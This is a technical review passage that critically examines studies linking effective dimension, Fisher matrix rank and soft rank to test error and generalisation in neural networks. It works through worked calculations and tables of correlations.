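These comparisons make sense only among models that fit the training data. In a linear example from the same paper, models too small to fit the data had very low effective dimensions and did not follow the trend. For the deep networks, Maddox and colleagues calculated correlations only among models with a training loss below 0.1.

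This limit does not hold the training loss fixed, however. Suppose a two-class classifier with one raw output has a loss of 0.1 on every example. It gives the correct class a probability p of 0.905, so the factor p(1 − p) in its Fisher matrix is 0.086. At a loss of 0.001, the factor is 0.001, and the eigenvalues are 86 times smaller even if the Jacobian is the same. A wider network can therefore have a lower effective dimension just because it fits the training labels more closely.

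The table shows the correlations with test error for the effective dimension and four alternatives:

| Measure | Varying width | Varying width and depth | Varying width, 20% of labels corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Logarithm of path-norm | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Path-norm | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Flatness, equal noise | −0.74 | −0.79 | 0.64 |
| Flatness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

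The path-norm is the square root of the sum of the network's outputs when every weight is squared and every input is 1. The flatness measures are 1/s², where s is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that keeps the average rise in training error within 0.1.

The effective dimension correlates well with test error, but the logarithm of the path-norm correlates slightly better. Maddox and colleagues also report correlations with test loss and the generalisation gap, and the log path-norm has the higher correlation in six of the nine comparisons overall. They introduced the logarithm after looking for ways to make the path-norm work on these problems. They still prefer the effective dimension because it is directly connected to the function the network computes, and because they found the log path-norm very sensitive to details such as network size.

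The success of a measure that uses only the weights suggests that the correlations with test error may reflect network size. Test error falls fairly smoothly with size among these networks, so any quantity that also falls smoothly with size will correlate with it. For example, 1/width and −log(width) have a correlation of 0.97 for widths spread evenly between 10 and 64, although neither involves any data. A correlation above 0.9 along a single trend in size is therefore weak evidence for a particular measure.

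The negative correlations for flatness with equal noise also come from network size. Random noise of size s in each of D weights has a total length of about s√D, so larger networks tolerate less noise per weight and appear sharper. But how well a measure performs depends heavily on which networks one compares. This kind of measure did well in a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, which compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and varied many training settings. The study did not include the effective dimension.

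### The eigenvalues left out

The Hessian of a ResNet18 has millions of eigenvalues, and Maddox and colleagues calculated about 100 of the largest, so their estimate of the effective dimension cannot be much above 100. They argue that the remaining eigenvalues contribute negligibly, but this depends on how many there are. A million eigenvalues, each 10,000 times smaller than the scale z, would together add about 100.

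They also checked the pattern on small networks, for which they could calculate every eigenvalue. The task was to separate two intertwined spirals using 3,000 points. Test loss and effective dimension both rose and then fell as the number of hidden layers grew from 1 to 15, and both fell and then changed little as the width grew from 1 to 30. These results are averages over 25 random datasets, and the 100-eigenvalue limit cannot explain them. Preliminary experiments with the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian gave similar results for double descent.

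The linear example is harder to interpret. It has 200 training points, 20 features that are noisy copies of the label, and a growing number of features that are pure noise. Maddox and colleagues report that the effective dimension rises and falls with the test error. But in linear regression, extra features cannot lower the effective dimension at a fixed scale, so the fall must come from a change in scale or some other detail of the calculation.

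### Moving along directions of low curvature

Maddox and colleagues also tested directly whether directions with small eigenvalues matter for predictions. They trained a classifier with 2,181 parameters on 1,000 points arranged in spirals, calculated all the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and moved the weights in random directions:

| Directions | Length of step | Effect on predicted classes |
|---|---|---|
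| Within the 500 of lowest curvature | about 10, half the length of the weight vector | none |
| Within the 3 of highest curvature | 0.1 | large change in the boundary between classes |

The loss was also flat across a plane chosen at random from the 2,000 directions of lowest curvature. It rose only after steps much longer than the weight vector.

They repeated the test with a convolutional network of about 62,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. This time they moved the weights in every direction except the 200 of highest curvature. More than 99% of both the training and the test images kept their predicted class, even when the steps were large.

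The result for test images is more informative, because a null direction of the sample matrix can still affect predictions on new inputs. In the earlier regression with 1,000 isotropic inputs and 100 samples, a step of length 1 along a null direction typically changes a new prediction by about 1, as much as a step in any other direction. But in the image network, most directions that barely affected predictions on the training images also barely affected predictions on the test images.

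Predicted classes are a coarse measure, though, because a network's probability for its chosen class can fall from 0.99 to 0.6 without changing the class. The experiment supports treating directions with small eigenvalues as redundant, but it cannot show that a network with more of them has a lower test error, because it does not compare networks with different effective dimensions.

### Larger networks with a smaller proportion of active directions

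Abbas and colleagues tested their local effective dimension on networks with two hidden layers. This measure counts boxes of a size set by the number of samples. The networks had between 20,000 and 100,000 parameters for MNIST, and between 500,000 and 10 million for CIFAR-10. Each result is an average over 10 training runs. On both datasets, larger networks had a lower test error and a lower effective dimension. The paper shows these relationships in graphs but gives no correlation coefficients.

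However, the graphs show the effective dimension divided by the number of parameters. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 10 million parameters, the paper gives this ratio as 0.218 and the effective dimension as about 2.19 million. By the paper's definition, the smallest CIFAR-10 network cannot have an effective dimension much above its 500,000 parameters. The effective dimension therefore rises at least fourfold between these two networks, while the test error falls. Abbas and colleagues prove an upper bound on error that contains the effective dimension, not the ratio, so as network size increases, the test error changes in the opposite direction from the bound.

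The value of 2.19 million also depends heavily on an approximation. Abbas and colleagues estimated the matrix with K-FAC, and used observed labels instead of labels drawn from the model. An exact empirical Fisher matrix from 60,000 images has a rank r of at most 60,000. Their definition fixes the trace at D, the number of parameters, so the effective dimension is highest when all r nonzero eigenvalues equal D/r. With q = 868, the value for 60,000 samples, this maximum is

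r log(1 + qD/r)/log q ≈ 105,000.

The K-FAC value is more than 20 times higher. This is possible because the rank of a K-FAC block is the product of the ranks of its two small matrices, and this product can be far greater than the number of images.

The continuity theorem of Abbas and colleagues does not limit the resulting error, because the exact matrix is singular everywhere.

Their second approximation was to evaluate the matrix only at the trained weights instead of averaging over a ball around them. Averaging over up to 1,000 random points in the ball changed the result by less than 0.01%. This is a weak test, because a ball of radius 1/√60,000 in 10 million dimensions allows an average change of only about 0.000001 per weight.

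### Fitting random labels

In their other experiment, Abbas and colleagues kept the network size fixed and replaced between 20% and 100% of the training labels with random ones. Test error and effective dimension both rose with the share of random labels. They interpret this as the network needing more active parameters to fit the noise.

Model size cannot explain this result, and neither can dividing by the number of parameters, because that number did not change. This also differs from linear regression, where the Fisher matrix is the same for real and random labels. In a nonlinear network, the labels affect the matrix because they affect the weights.

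Random labels could also raise the count just by leaving more examples with sizeable errors, because examples that the network fits almost perfectly contribute almost nothing to the empirical Fisher. Training stopped after 600 passes through the data even if some errors remained. Repeating the calculation with labels drawn from the model would separate the two effects.

Abbas and colleagues say that several older measures, including norms and sharpness, do not correlate with test error in general. But they plot only the local effective dimension, so their graphs do not show whether it correlates better with test error than those measures do on the same networks. The paper also reports 60,000 training and 20,000 test images for each dataset, which is more than either contains.

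### Rank increases while test error falls

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues measured the exact rank, up to numerical precision, without dividing it by the number of parameters. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of equal width on 6,000 MNIST images for 1,000 passes. The widths ranged from 1 to 85, giving networks with 809 to 82,205 parameters.

Every network of width 12 or more classified all the training images correctly. Between widths 12 and 85, the test error fell from 10.1% to 5.8%, while the ranks on the training and test images rose. If rank is used to measure complexity, the simplest network that fits the training images therefore has one of the highest test errors among those that fit.

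The ranks on real images grew more and more slowly as the networks became wider. Up to width 25, the ranks on the 6,000 training images and the 20,000 test images were almost equal, so more images would probably not have raised the training rank. Beyond that width, the training rank fell below the test rank. On 40,000 inputs of random noise, the rank was almost always the highest that rescaling allows.

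Bona-Pellissier and colleagues attribute the slower growth to training, which they argue favours parameters of low rank. The size of the training set also contributes. With ten classes, 6,000 images allow a rank of at most 6,000 × 9 = 54,000, whereas rescaling alone would permit 81,950 at width 85. So from about width 60, the number of images limits the training rank whatever the weights are. This limit does not affect the test rank, because 20,000 images allow a rank of up to 180,000.

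They also made the task harder by corrupting the inputs or labels. They report that the rank on training and test images correlates with the complexity of the task and can reach its maximum when the inputs are very noisy.

For noisy inputs, part of this effect probably comes from the noise itself rather than from learning. Pixels that are black in every clean image produce null directions, and noise removes them. With 30 units in the first layer, 100 such pixels would account for up to 3,000 null directions. To isolate the effect of the task, one could measure the rank of every trained network on the same images.

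### Soft rank and sharpness

Shoham and colleagues varied more settings at once than the other studies. They used two fully connected networks and one convolutional network, three image datasets, training sets of 5,000 to 20,000 images, three learning rates, three batch sizes and seven strengths of weight decay. To make the full Fisher matrix manageable, they reduced every image to 7 × 7 grey pixels. They then compared measures calculated from the training data with the generalisation gap, using Kendall's rank correlation:

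| Measure | Exact Fisher matrix | K-FAC | Diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Trace | 0.28 | – | – |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | – | – |

The log-determinant here is ½ Σ log(1 + λ/z), the complexity term from Bayesian model comparison. Kendall's correlation compares all pairs of networks. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.84 means that the soft rank puts 92% of pairs in the correct order. The largest eigenvalue orders 54% correctly, which is little better than chance.

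The weak results for the trace and the largest eigenvalue agree with earlier doubts about sharpness. Shoham and colleagues cite 2023 work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that the largest eigenvalue can even correlate negatively with the generalization gap.

The comparison favours the soft rank and the log-determinant because they contain the scale z, while the trace and the largest eigenvalue do not. Shoham and colleagues set z to the weight decay used in training, which they varied by a factor of 10 million for each size of training set. Stronger weight decay tends to reduce the gap, and it also lowers the soft rank by raising z. The soft rank could therefore order many of the networks correctly even if their Fisher matrices were identical.

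The single correlation coefficient for all the networks does not separate the information in the eigenvalues from the information in z. A fair comparison would include the weight decay itself as a measure, or compare only networks with the same weight decay. Jiang and colleagues took the second approach in their large study, where they also calculated correlations among networks that differed in a single setting.

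The strongest weight decay, z = 20 with 5,000 images, also shows that a small gap does not imply a small test error. A ten-class network with all its weights at zero has a loss of log 10, or about 2.3. The penalty z|θ|²/2 cannot exceed this at the best solution, so the squared length of the weight vector is at most 0.23. Such a network gives nearly the same prediction for every image, so its gap and soft rank are close to zero, but its test error is close to that of guessing.

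Shoham and colleagues also used their full formula, which multiplies the soft rank by the error-to-uncertainty ratio α, to estimate the size of the gap, not just how the networks are ordered by it. With α calculated from test data, the estimates were close to the measured gaps, while the earlier approximation, which leaves out the rank, gave estimates that were far too low. K-FAC made the estimates somewhat too high, and using only the diagonal made them much too high. This agrees with the paper's theorem that setting the blocks between layers to zero never lowers the soft rank.

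The estimate needs test labels, so it cannot replace a test set, but it helps explain the gap by separating the contribution of the eigenvalues from that of overconfidence. The value of α calculated from training data had little relation to the gap. The soft rank also predicted the order of the gaps less accurately among networks that overfitted more.

### Effective ranks of features

Li and Xu measured the effective rank of the features in each layer instead of using the Fisher matrix. They report that these ranks fall during training, and that their complexity measure, which combines the ranks with the layer widths, falls as networks become larger. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers ended with an effective rank close to zero. They also report that stochastic gradient descent with momentum tends to find low-complexity solutions.

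In the K-FAC approximation, the rank of a layer's block of the Fisher matrix is the rank of the layer's input features multiplied by the rank of the errors passed back to it. If a layer's 1,000 input features vary in only 20 directions, the rank of its block is at most a fiftieth of what it could otherwise be.

A layer can have an effective rank near zero and still pass information on. Its features must vary in at least one direction, so its ordinary rank is at least 1, but its effective rank can be near zero if every eigenvalue is far below the chosen scale. Shrinking one layer's features by a factor of 100 and enlarging the next layer's weights by the same factor can produce a near-zero effective rank without changing the network's output. The bound of Li and Xu also takes account of the sizes of the weights, so a fair comparison needs the whole measure and not only the ranks.

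The ranks fall during training, which fits the idea that learning compresses features. But test error also falls over most of a training run, so the two falling together does not show that a network with more compressed features will predict better than another with the same training error.

### Changing the dimension and holding the rest fixed

Most of these experiments vary a factor such as the width, the labels or the weight decay, and then measure both the effective dimension and the test error. A more direct test changes the effective dimension while keeping the training data, training loss and architecture the same.

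Rescaling is one such test, and we can know its result without an experiment. In the earlier linear network with 4 hidden units, rescaling the two layers changed the effective dimension but not the predictions, so the test error stayed the same. The effective dimension at a fixed scale therefore does not by itself cause low test error. It can be informative only if training gives the networks being compared weights of similar scale. Weight decay helps with this, but it does not make networks of different widths comparable.

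Pastori and colleagues instead built regression models, based on Fourier series, whose effective dimension they could choose. They found that a high effective dimension tends to help a model with no bias towards the function it has to learn, while a low one tends to be better for a model that already has a suitable bias.

Ridge regression shows why. Suppose that there are 1,000 samples, 100 independent inputs, noise of variance 1, a penalty of z = 1 and a true function that depends on a single input and has variance 1. One model uses all the inputs at their original scale. The other divides 90 of them by 100, which gives it a strong bias towards the remaining 10. The formula based on learnabilities gives these errors:

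| Model | Effective dimension | Error if the true input is one of the 10 | Error if it is one of the 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scales | about 100 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 90 inputs divided by 100 | about 18 | 0.011 | 0.85 |

The model with the lower effective dimension has a tenth of the other model's test error in the first case and almost eight times as much in the second. Its effective dimension is the same in both cases because the eigenvalues do not depend on which input matters. In the second case, it also fits the training data poorly, so the problem would be visible in its training error. This is a good reason to compare effective dimensions only between models with similar training errors.

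For deep networks, one could add the effective dimension to the training loss as a penalty. Li and Xu suggest using their bound in this way, and Shoham and colleagues prove an inequality that lets one penalise the soft rank using small batches of data. If the penalty lowered the test error compared with ordinary training at the same training loss and weight decay, that would be stronger evidence than a correlation across networks of different sizes. The experiment would still need to compare the penalty with others, since many kinds of regularisation lower both the test error and the effective dimension.
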